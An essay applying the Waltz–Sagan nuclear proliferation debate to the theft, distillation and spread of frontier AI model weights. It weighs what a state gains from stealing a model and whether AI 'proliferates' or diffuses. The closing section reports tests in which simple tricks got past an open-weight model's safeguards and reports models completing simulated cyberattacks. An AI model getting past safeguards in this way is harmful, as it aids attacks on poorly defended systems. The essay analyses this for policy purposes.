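# Proliferation optimism and pessimism applied to the spread of frontier AI

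## The Waltz–Sagan debate over the spread of nuclear weapons

Proliferation optimism is the view that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons makes war between their owners less likely, while proliferation pessimism is the view that it makes war or catastrophe more likely. Both views took their standard form in a debate between the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan. Waltz made the case for optimism in his 1981 paper *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*. Sagan replied in *More Will Be Worse*, his half of their 1995 joint book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. They continued the debate in later editions, and by the third they had added chapters on India and Pakistan, on Iraq, North Korea and Iran, and on complete disarmament.

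The same question now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable computers. A rival state that steals them can become a holder, able to run a frontier model independently of the company that developed it. Rival holders might grow careful of one another, as Waltz expected of nuclear states, or they might make the kinds of mistakes Sagan described. Much depends on what Waltz and Sagan argued, and on which parts of their arguments rest on features specific to nuclear weapons.

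### Deterrence, defence and two kinds of attack

Waltz distinguishes two ways a state can keep another from attacking. It can build defences so strong that an attack looks hopeless. This is dissuasion by defence, which other writers often call deterrence by denial. Or it can leave an attack feasible but threaten to retaliate so harshly that the gain would not be worth it. This is deterrence by punishment, and Waltz reserves the word "deterrence" for it because to deter literally means to stop someone by frightening him. The Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built along its German border, was purely a defence and could not punish an attacker. A purely deterrent force cannot block an attack and works only by making the attacker fear retaliation.

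Nuclear weapons are suited to punishment because they let a state hurt an enemy without first defeating its army. But a threat to punish deters little if the attacker can destroy those weapons in a first strike. It is therefore important to have a second-strike force, which can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. If neither side has such a force, each has a reason to strike first, if only because it fears the other will.

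A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it fears that its rival is about to strike, and it hopes to blunt the blow. In a preventive attack, the stronger state strikes a rival that is gaining on it but is not about to attack, so as to act before its advantage is gone. Israel's air raid on an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981 was preventive. The remedy for one kind of attack does not stop the other. Pre-emption stops making sense once both sides have second-strike forces, but the stronger state is tempted to attack preventively earlier, while the weaker side is still building its force and has nothing to strike back with.

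### Waltz's argument

Waltz begins by saying he finds the usual fears about new nuclear states odd, because people expect these states to do to one another what existing nuclear states have never done. His long argument against those fears covers a good deal of Cold War strategy, but it can be reduced to four premises, a conclusion and a condition.

1. States look after their own security, because no authority above them will do it.
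2. Their rulers are sensitive to costs.
3. A few warheads that survive an attack can do unacceptable damage.
4. Small nuclear forces are easy to hide and to move, so an attacker can never be sure of destroying all of them.
5. War between nuclear states therefore becomes very unlikely.
6. This holds provided that the weapons spread gradually.

Waltz did not use this numbering. In his closing list of reasons, he also gives weight to the fact that the Cold War world had only two great powers.

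Waltz argues that because states must provide for their own security, the chances of peace depend on how hard it is for each to feel safe. Countries that rely on conventional armies want territory because it gives them room to retreat and regroup. Nuclear weapons remove this motive for conquest by letting a country punish any invader. They also remove the need to match a rival weapon for weapon, since the relative size of the two forces doesn't matter if neither side can disarm the other. Waltz expects poorer nuclear states to stop at modest arsenals because they cannot afford larger ones.

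Waltz assumes less about rulers than it may seem when he calls them "sensitive to costs," a phrase he takes from the strategist Shai Feldman, who applied it to Arab leaders. He needs only that rulers want to go on having a country to rule, not that they are wise or calculate well. He draws a contrast with the Crimean War, which Britain and France blundered into in 1853 and 1854 on scant information and vague plans, expecting an easy victory over Russia. The prospect of a war with few losses encourages that kind of carelessness. Waltz expects the same sort of people to behave differently when a mistake could destroy their cities.

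Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in the 1960s, variously defined "unacceptable damage" to the Soviet Union as the destruction of a fifth to a quarter of its people and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz calls such estimates of what deterrence requires absurdly high. He asks whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons at the risk of two surviving bombs falling on Tripoli and Benghazi. He also argues that deterrence can work even if the attacker cannot estimate the harm accurately. Before a conventional war, leaders can persuade themselves that they will probably win and that defeat would be bearable, and they are often wrong. With nuclear weapons such errors stop mattering, because a ruler who is unsure whether he would lose two cities or ten no longer considers taking the risk.

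Waltz argues that even a small nuclear power could hide its weapons. If terrorists could conceal a bomb in a packing case, as people readily believe, a government should find it no harder. To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to know how many warheads it has, where each one is, and that nobody will move or fire them first. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command could promise to destroy only 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island. A minor power might also deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its neighbours guess at a larger number.

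Waltz also uses these points to answer the standard puzzle of why anyone should believe a deterrent threat. Retaliating after an attack recovers nothing and may bring more warheads down on the retaliator, so a cool-headed victim might hold back, and a ruthless attacker might count on that. Waltz replies that deterrence depends on the attacker's decision, and the attacker would have to bet its survival on the victim's restraint. In his words, "uncertainty of response, not certainty, is required for deterrence".

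A simple calculation, which is not in Waltz, shows how much deterrence depends on the size of the damage. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the victim does not retaliate and loses *L* if it does, and let *p* be the chance of retaliation. The attacker comes out ahead on average only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is a hundred times the gain, a chance of retaliation of about 1 per cent is enough to make the attack a losing one on average. If the loss is only twice the gain, the chance has to exceed one in three. Waltz worries little about credibility, small arsenals and unreliable missiles because he takes *L* to be enormous. All three would become concerns again for a weapon that does less harm.

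Waltz's conclusion has limits that both admirers and critics tend to leave out. He thinks deterrence protects only what plainly belongs to a state and is vital to it. Where land is in dispute, he says, "deterrent writs do not run", and he expects fighting to continue at the edges of great-power interests. He also grants that a minor nuclear state may one day fire some of its weapons, but thinks a few warheads would sober everyone and the fighting would quickly subside. This is the least supported part of the paper. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate book's second edition, objects that Waltz supports the idea with little besides intuition, and that a country that has just lost a city might well retaliate in kind. In later writing Waltz grew bolder and put the probability of major war among nuclear states at close to zero.

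Waltz's argument also depends on the spread being gradual, which he considers better than either no spread or rapid spread. He avoids the word "proliferation" for new owners because it suggests a faster spread than has occurred. Counting India and Israel, seven states had acquired the bomb in the first 35 years. Slow change gives states time to learn to live with the weapons and to understand how the weapons limit what they can do. He says little else about why rapid spread would be dangerous, and he hardly needed to, because he was confident that it would not happen. Later counts supported him. President Kennedy speculated in 1963 that fifteen to twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but Waltz, writing in 2010 in *Waltz Responds*, counted nine. He explained that the number was low because most countries feel secure enough without them.

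Waltz's argument also implies that the slowness and difficulty of building nuclear weapons affect which states get them. A weapons program takes years of steady spending and teams of skilled people before it produces anything. Waltz infers that shaky governments, whose leaders have to deal with immediate problems, will seldom start one. The states that end up with the bomb are therefore more likely to be able to look after it. He applies this reasoning even to a state that buys its weapons, since it would still have to hire technicians to maintain and control them.

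### Sagan's reply

Sagan accepts that nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone in it, and that leaders know this. He asks instead what has to go right for deterrence to hold, and names three requirements:

1. There must be no preventive war during the transition, when one state has nuclear weapons and its rival is still building them.
2. Both states must develop forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate.
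3. The arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

Waltz had drawn up a list in 1981 that overlaps a good deal with Sagan's. He required that part of the force appear able to survive an attack, that its survival not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and that nobody be able to set off the weapons by accident or without orders. These requirements all describe a finished arsenal, while Sagan's list begins with the dangerous period before the arsenal exists. Waltz does discuss preventive strikes, but he thinks them unpromising because a strike that leaves the rival's potential intact has to be repeated, and the risk is too great once the rival may have a warhead or two.

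Optimists believe that new nuclear states will meet the requirements because doing so is so obviously in their interest. Sagan (2001) doubts this in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*. He writes that pessimists start from the fact that military organizations and civilian bureaucracies, rather than states and statesmen, control nuclear weapons. An air force may not act in the interests of the nation it serves, so his doubt does not depend on mad dictators or failing states. To predict what such organizations will do with the weapons, he uses organization theory, the study of how large bodies such as firms and armies actually make decisions.

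He draws on two of its themes. One is that organizations have only limited, or "bounded," rationality. No one in a large organization can survey every option, so its members settle for the first solution that seems good enough, and they look for problems where experience and training have taught them to look. To coordinate thousands of people, organizations rely on routines, standard procedures that staff follow without weighing each case afresh and that tend to outlive the circumstances that made them sensible. Organizations also suffer from goal displacement, in which people come to pursue a narrow measure of success and lose sight of the real objective it once stood in for.

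The other theme is internal politics. The parts of an organization have different goals, as a firm's sales and production departments do, and the result may benefit one unit but harm the organization as a whole.

The American bomber force of the 1950s illustrates all of this. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that would have carried out nuclear retaliation, planned to send its bombers in a crisis to bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. The plan was based on routines from the Second World War, when the air force had not had to fear air strikes on its long-range bomber bases. It would have put the retaliatory force within easy reach of a surprise Soviet nuclear attack. Air force rules added to the danger by requiring SAC to crowd the facilities on each base together to save money on pipelines, utilities and roads.

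Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, pointed out the danger. Sagan reports that officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) resisted because they feared outside interference in their operations, embarrassment before Congress, and a loss of confidence in their own units. The air force switched its plans to bases in the United States and in-flight refuelling only after the analysts went around SAC and briefed the air force's senior leaders. Nobody involved wanted the bombers to be destroyed on the ground, but efforts to save money on pipelines and protect the command left the deterrent vulnerable for a time.

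The navy's leadership did not want the Polaris missile, even though it made possible the missile submarine, which is very hard to find on patrol and became the safest weapon in the American arsenal. Budgets were shrinking, and senior officers worried that missiles would take money from traditional ships. They suggested that SAC should pay. Even submariners were unenthusiastic, because they thought submarines existed to sink ships with torpedoes. To get the program through, Polaris's supporters inside the navy had to seek the backing of the Killian Committee, a group of civilian outsiders.

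Sagan attributes the two episodes to causes that would apply to any military. Concrete shelters use money that could buy more aircraft. Officers who expect to strike first, or to launch on warning, see little need for forces that can survive an attack. Crews who build every site to the same pattern can expose even a well-hidden force, because the enemy's photo-interpreters learn what to look for. Organizations also seldom review a practice that seems to be working, so they may discover a flaw only when someone exploits it.

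Sagan chose the United States partly because it has the most open records and partly because it is a hard test of his argument. If a professional military under firm civilian control made such mistakes, others should make worse ones. This reasoning is fair, but the cases also offer Waltz some support. The United States did end up with a survivable force, and no one attacked while it lacked one, so a follower of Waltz could say that the national interest prevailed in the end. Sagan replies that it prevailed because civilians with authority over the military forced the change, and that many new nuclear states have no such civilians or are run by the officers themselves. I think the historical episodes establish fairly firmly that there was a delay between needing a survivable force and having one, but they do not show how often such a delay ends in war.

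Sagan argues the same way about the other two requirements. He argues that officers favour preventive war more than civilians do because of their training and outlook. His argument about accidents builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which are accidents that a system's structure makes inevitable over time.

### Where the two disagree

Waltz and Sagan disagree less than their titles, "More May Be Better" and "More Will Be Worse", suggest. Both think that nuclear war would be ruinous, that every state has an interest in avoiding it, and that deterrence needs forces that are safe from attack and accident. They disagree about whether a state's interest in safety predicts its conduct. Waltz says we need not wonder whether new nuclear states will take good care of their weapons, because "they have every incentive to do so". For Sagan, this sentence exemplifies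 Waltz's mistake, which is to treat what a state should do as a prediction of what it will do.

Sagan's best argument here uses Waltz's own words. Both superpowers built far more warheads than deterrence required, and Waltz attributed the excess to decades of "fuzzy thinking" inside the two countries. Sagan asks why, if such thinking can lead a state to spend billions on weapons it does not need, it could not also lead a state to build inadequate forces. This is hard to answer. Waltz can still reply that governments will take more trouble to avoid a vulnerable force, which risks the country, than a surplus of warheads, which wastes money. That is plausible, though it is again a claim about incentives.

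An older idea of Waltz's does not require states to be rational. In his general theory of international politics, states that do badly "fall by the wayside" and the rest imitate the successful, much as competition weeds out firms. Sagan accepts this as theory but points out that for a nuclear state, falling by the wayside means using its weapons, so the process that eliminates failing states would itself be catastrophic.

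Waltz and Sagan come close to agreeing about the size of arsenals. Waltz thinks that the command and control problems that trouble Americans come from having large arsenals, and that a state with a handful of warheads will not have them. Sagan doubts that new nuclear states will avoid these problems, but he also thinks small forces are safer, and he would like the United States and Russia to copy those new nuclear states that keep few weapons and store the parts separately.

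A review in The National Interest argues that if Sagan objects only that organizations manage the weapons badly, then well-managed weapons would make the world safer, and he has conceded the heart of Waltz's case. That follows logically, but it weakens Sagan's position less than it seems to, because he does not expect organizations to manage the weapons well. The reviewer's own objection to Waltz would apply even to perfectly run arsenals. Waltz pictures war as something an attacker starts and a defender deters, but in 1939 neither Britain nor Germany wanted a war with the other that year; each hoped that the other would give way over Poland. Two nuclear states that both accept Waltz's reasoning might likewise stand firm in a crisis, each sure that the other will back down.

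The burden of proof is also uneven. In Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This is too severe a test of the 1981 argument, since Waltz claimed only that war becomes unlikely. It has more force as advice to a government, because a policy that lowers the yearly risk of war can still be bad if the wars that remain are destructive enough.

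Applying the debate to frontier AI requires testing each of these premises again, because several were easy to grant for nuclear weapons. A warhead can plainly destroy a city, but it is much less clear what the holder of a frontier model could do to a rival, or whether the rival could prevent it. The calculation of gains and losses depends on the answers to both questions. Warheads are small enough to hide on a truck, whereas a model needs both its weights and the computing power to run them, so "survivable" has to be defined for the two together. Waltz could cite the record as evidence that nuclear weapons spread gradually, but frontier AI may spread faster, because a state could acquire in one theft what took the developer years to build. Sagan's argument also needs adapting, because he studied air forces and navies, whereas companies build most frontier AI. All of this presupposes knowing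 what a state gains by stealing a set of model weights.

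## What a state gains by stealing a frontier AI model

A state that copies the weights of a frontier model gets a working model without paying for the research behind it. To use the model as its developer does, the state also needs computing power to train and run AI models, and people who can make use of the results. How much the theft is worth depends on which of these the state already has.

### Four things a rival may lack

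A rival may lack the weights, the compute to run them at scale, the compute and know-how to train a successor, or the institutions to put a model to use.

Weights are easy to move. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). If each number takes up one byte, the model is 2.8 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over six hours. At a hundredth of that speed, which might attract less notice, the copying would take 26 days.

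Running the model is harder. The same 2.8 terabytes must fit in the memory of AI chips while the model runs, so each copy needs a group of at least 28 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. One group can answer many requests at once, but a state that wants to use AI throughout its government and army needs data centres full of such groups. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which had both the weights and the engineers who made them, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

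A state needs more than stolen weights to train a successor model. The weights are the end product of training and don't include the data, the code, the failed experiments or the engineers' experience. The state can adapt the stolen model with further training and use it as a research assistant, but it can't learn from the weights how to build the next one. Similarly, Soviet spies obtained the design of the American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium.

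To benefit from a stolen model, a ministry or an army has to choose tasks for it, connect it to internal records, check its work and change what the staff do. AI is a general-purpose technology, one used across the whole economy, so most of the gains come only with wide adoption. A hacking unit is an exception because it is small, already exists and knows what it wants to use the model for.

### Four ways to get a model

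Theft is only one way for a rival to gain a capability. A developer may publish its model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". A rival may also develop its own model independently, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distiller sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and uses the answers as training data. This produces a different model with part of the original's ability, without access to the original weights.

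| Route | Weights | Compute to run them | Means to train a successor | Institutions that use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | An exact copy | None | Little, beyond the model's help with research | None |
| Distillation | New weights with part of the ability | None | Training data and some practice | None |
| Open release | An exact copy, usually of a model behind the frontier | None, though outside firms may host it | Little, beyond any methods the developer publishes | None |
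| Independent development | The developer's own | Some, since training requires chips | Yes | None directly |

None of the first three routes supplies compute, and distillation uses it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that extracting a model's abilities at scale requires advanced chips.

Distillation has one advantage over theft: the distiller can switch to newer models as they are released. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone who had stolen the older model's weights would have had to break in again to get the new ones.

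### The record so far

The public accusations of 2026 are mostly about distillation. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time. According to the national security law journal Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

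The US government then made the same accusation. In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo blaming actors mostly based in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of trying to extract functions from Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

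These remain allegations, and some parts are better supported than others. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and it says it traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies. It also says some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These claims are fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, and it used the same post to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

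It is far less certain how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these show how hard the companies tried, not how much they gained. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that September. R1 itself dates from early 2025. The mistake does not clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

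Evidence of distillation is not evidence that anyone has copied a model's weights. Copying would also be harder to detect from outside. Distillers have to send their questions through the developer's own service, whereas a careful intruder leaves the original file in place and may leave no sign of having read it. A company that discovered such a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the thief would also want to keep it secret, so a lack of public cases would be little evidence either way. In 2024, the RAND Corporation described 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights and warned that laboratories would need years of further investment to keep out the most capable states. Both the defences and the attackers' tools have changed in the more than two years since.

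### How far behind the followers are

A state that steals a frontier model gains the difference between that model and the best one it could have had anyway. The alternative is the best domestic model for a state with its own AI industry, and the best freely downloadable model for other states. Estimates of how far these alternatives trail the frontier are therefore a rough measure of how much a state gains from a theft.

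The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the American frontier of 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

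On these figures, a state that steals a model already on sale gets about three months ahead of what it can download for free, which is surprisingly little for an operation that might cause a diplomatic crisis.

A state could gain more by stealing a model the developer hasn't released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief inside the laboratory could take those as well as the models on sale. Nobody outside the developer can measure how far such a model is ahead of the open-weight ones.

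The other case is hacking, where followers seem to be further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the scores of frontier models from six to seven months earlier. In July Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model. Yet Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent on a British and American government test of cyberattack ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. On Raschka's general index, the same model was only 95 days behind when its weights were released. A follower can apparently do well on broad tests and still lack the ability that a rival's military would most want.

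The Republican chairmen of two House committees disagree. In a November report, they write that nobody should still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their main evidence is an American developer's statement in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, that American model had been deemed too dangerous for general release. But a five-month lag is not very different from a six-month one. The chairmen's stronger argument is that a short lag is no comfort if the ability is dangerous when it arrives.

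Raschka's dates imply that Claude Fable 5 reached the public around 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. If Moonshot used large amounts of data from Fable 5 to train K3, as alleged, the data could have shaped only the last stages of training, and distillation can transfer something useful in little more than a month. Blocking distillation might then widen the lag, which would make stealing the weights more attractive.

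### What a thief can do with a tenth of the compute

A hypothetical case helps to separate the quality of a state's best model from the number of copies it can run. Suppose a developer has enough compute to run 100,000 copies of its newest model, Model A, at once. A rival state has a tenth as much compute, equally efficient chips and software, and a best model that is six months behind. It steals Model A on the day the developer finishes it.

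The thief can now run 10,000 copies of Model A. It could already run about 10,000 copies of a weaker model, so the theft has improved each copy without adding any. Six months later, the developer finishes Model B and moves its compute to the new model. The thief is still running Model A and is six months behind again. Suppose that training Model B took the developer three months. With a tenth of the compute and the same methods, the thief would need thirty months, and the developer would have finished several more models by then. The thief has to steal again, distil a newer model, or stay behind.

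The example understates the thief's relative capacity because the developer, unlike the thief, has to reserve compute for training. If the developer reserves half, it runs only 50,000 copies, and the thief has a fifth as many rather than a tenth. The thief can also buy or rent more chips, or find ways to run the model with less compute. And some jobs don't need many copies. If 500 are enough to search a rival's electricity grid for weaknesses, both sides can do it, however many more copies the developer has.

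A stolen model would fall behind as the frontier advances. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024. At that rate, a stolen frontier model would be about 8 points behind after roughly seven months, which is the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Waltz compared missiles with battleships to show what was special about missiles, but the comparison also applies to stolen models. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships fight one another. Missiles do not, so a better missile on one side leaves the other side's missiles as dangerous as before. A stolen model used to defend a network becomes less useful as attackers get newer models, just as older battleships did after *Dreadnought*. If the model is used to attack a water company that hasn't updated its software in ten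 years, it remains as effective after the developer's next release.

### Does AI spread gradually enough for Waltz?

Waltz thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons spread slowly, because rapid changes in international conditions can unsettle states. There were seven nuclear states in 1981, and he would have been surprised to see that number double within the decade. As a rough standard, he thought the spread would be too fast if new owners could not adapt to the weapons.

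Stealing weights seems to fail this standard. A state that builds a bomb has years to decide who may order its use and to train the people who will look after it, whereas one that steals a model may have it within days, before anyone outside its intelligence service knows the model exists.

Limited compute restores some of the delay, but only for uses that need a lot of compute. A state that steals a model to speed up its industry or weapons research has to build data centres and reorganize the work, and both sides can watch this happen and adapt. A hacking campaign can start as soon as a modest number of copies are running. So a theft whose economic effects are gradual can still have sudden effects on security, which is what Waltz's condition is about.

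Waltz also argued that wars most often come from miscalculation, and that fast technical change had made it harder for states to judge one another's strength. A state that steals a model can test it and learn exactly how good its rival's is, which might even calm a thief that had imagined something worse. But the victim may wrongly believe it is still ahead. It can estimate the thief's compute from data centres and chip sales, but it cannot tell from these which weights the thief is running.

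Waltz was also thinking of a weapon that changes little while its owners get used to it. Nuclear states had decades to work out what a warhead could do. Frontier AI capabilities change every few months, even if no new state acquires them, and each release or theft can alter who is ahead. A model may be replaced before states have learned to live with it.

An optimist who wants to keep to Waltz's terms could answer that we should measure proliferation by usable capability rather than by possession of weights, and that usable capability spreads at the pace of chips, power stations and trained people. This defence is reasonable for uses of AI that depend on scale. For other uses, the optimist would have to show that a few thousand copies of a stolen model cannot seriously harm another state, or explain why sudden spread is safe, a claim Waltz never made.

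A consistent optimist should also want laboratories to guard their weights well. Waltz recommended "measured and selective" spread, in which the United States would oppose some nuclear programs and quietly accept others. Theft takes that choice away, because the thief decides who gets the model and when.

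## Whether "proliferation" is the right description of AI diffusion

Whether to count stolen weights or usable capability depends on whether AI is proliferating or diffusing. Proliferation is the spread of a weapon. Analysts measure it by counting owners, and everyone except the new owner normally regards another owner as bad news. Diffusion is the spread of a useful technology through a society. Economists measure it by how many people use the technology and how much they do with it, and they normally welcome an increase. Waltz was unusual in expecting proliferation to do good, but he too counted owners.

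The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the diffusion view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish the invention of a method, its development into products, the decision by a person or firm to adopt a product, and diffusion, the slower social process by which adoption grows. A study they cite found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has risen since, but these figures show that AI could seem widespread in the United States when measured by users even though it had barely spread when measured by hours. Nuclear proliferation has no comparable measure of degree, because a state either has nuclear weapons or does not.

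### The case against calling it a weapon

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), begin with the breadth of AI's uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb is the application of fission that matters most in world politics. AI, by contrast, is a general-purpose technology, and Horowitz and Kahn expect most of it to do commercial work and much military AI to help people make decisions rather than to fire weapons. They are right about AI as a whole, but a mostly harmless technology can still have dangerous uses. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is mostly used as fertilizer, but many governments restrict who may buy it because people have made bombs from it.

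Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no threshold. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the value of AI rises continuously with its performance. Nuclear states can be counted, give or take a doubtful case such as Israel, which has never announced a test, but counting the developers that have frontier AI requires first choosing a cutoff. On the lags measured in early December 2026, a cutoff four months behind the American frontier would include Moonshot's best model but exclude Amazon's. Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, which is that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, might give its first owner a lasting lead and so divide states into haves and have-nots. They regard the concept as ambiguous and unproven.

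In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two things a government might want to control: the frontier, which keeps moving, and a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid. AI in general has no threshold, but a particular dangerous task comes close to having one, because below some level of skill the model's help is useless to the novice.

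Another objection is that private companies build most frontier AI and make money by letting as many people as possible use it, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs and kept them. This matters for Waltz's argument, which is about rulers who would lose their countries if they miscalculated, because a company's directors risk much less. But a technology can still be a weapon if private companies own it. Private companies also make fighter aircraft, and governments decide where they may sell them.

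The most developed theory concerns the difficulty of telling civilian uses from military ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the rest of the economy and the armed forces. As it increases, inspectors learn more about matters outside their job. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks, so states could tolerate intrusive nuclear inspections.

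AI does badly on both dimensions. Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To verify that a general model had no forbidden military use, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and its users' plans for it, which would reveal military and commercial secrets to them.

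The difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI is a good reason to doubt that nuclear-style inspections would work, but a weaker reason to drop the word "proliferation". Biotechnology has the same problem, yet people commonly speak of the proliferation of biological weapons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* observes that a fermenter may hold beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Vaynman and Volpe think that governments can sharpen the distinction. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets started out with much the same launch arrangements. By the 1970s the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while the space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Armies might likewise run their AI on separate hardware or give it a verifiable watermark. Such markers would suit a government that wants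 others to know what it is doing, but someone who stole a model would have no reason to add them.

The last objection is that power comes more from adopting a technology than from possessing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is its best-known advocate. In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of his work, countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, and this strongly affects their power and growth. Their example is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. A government that stole the plans of a dynamo in the 1880s would still have needed its country's factories to make these changes.

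If Ding is right, owning a frontier model matters little on its own, and counting who has one measures the wrong thing. But his argument is about economic and national power, and harm can come sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker can do damage without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. They now base their argument about misuse on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more.

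### Abilities that resemble weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that comparing AI with electricity or the printing press leaves out the danger. It instead compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also have peaceful uses and can also kill on a vast scale. This comparison is far-fetched for most of what AI does, but much closer when AI helps with cyberattacks or pathogens.

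Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's exploit-building model, in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The testers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so the comparison deserves some caution. Independently of Anthropic, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the model is still far from dependable at such attacks, since it failed most of the scenarios and may have completed some of the others by luck.

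Unlike a warhead, skill at finding software flaws also protects people. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Kapoor and Narayanan give the older example of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have outperformed people at finding flaws for years, and anyone could download them, but they became mainly a tool of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended. The spread of such models may even benefit organizations that repair their software quickly, but it is close to the spread of a weapon for those that never do.

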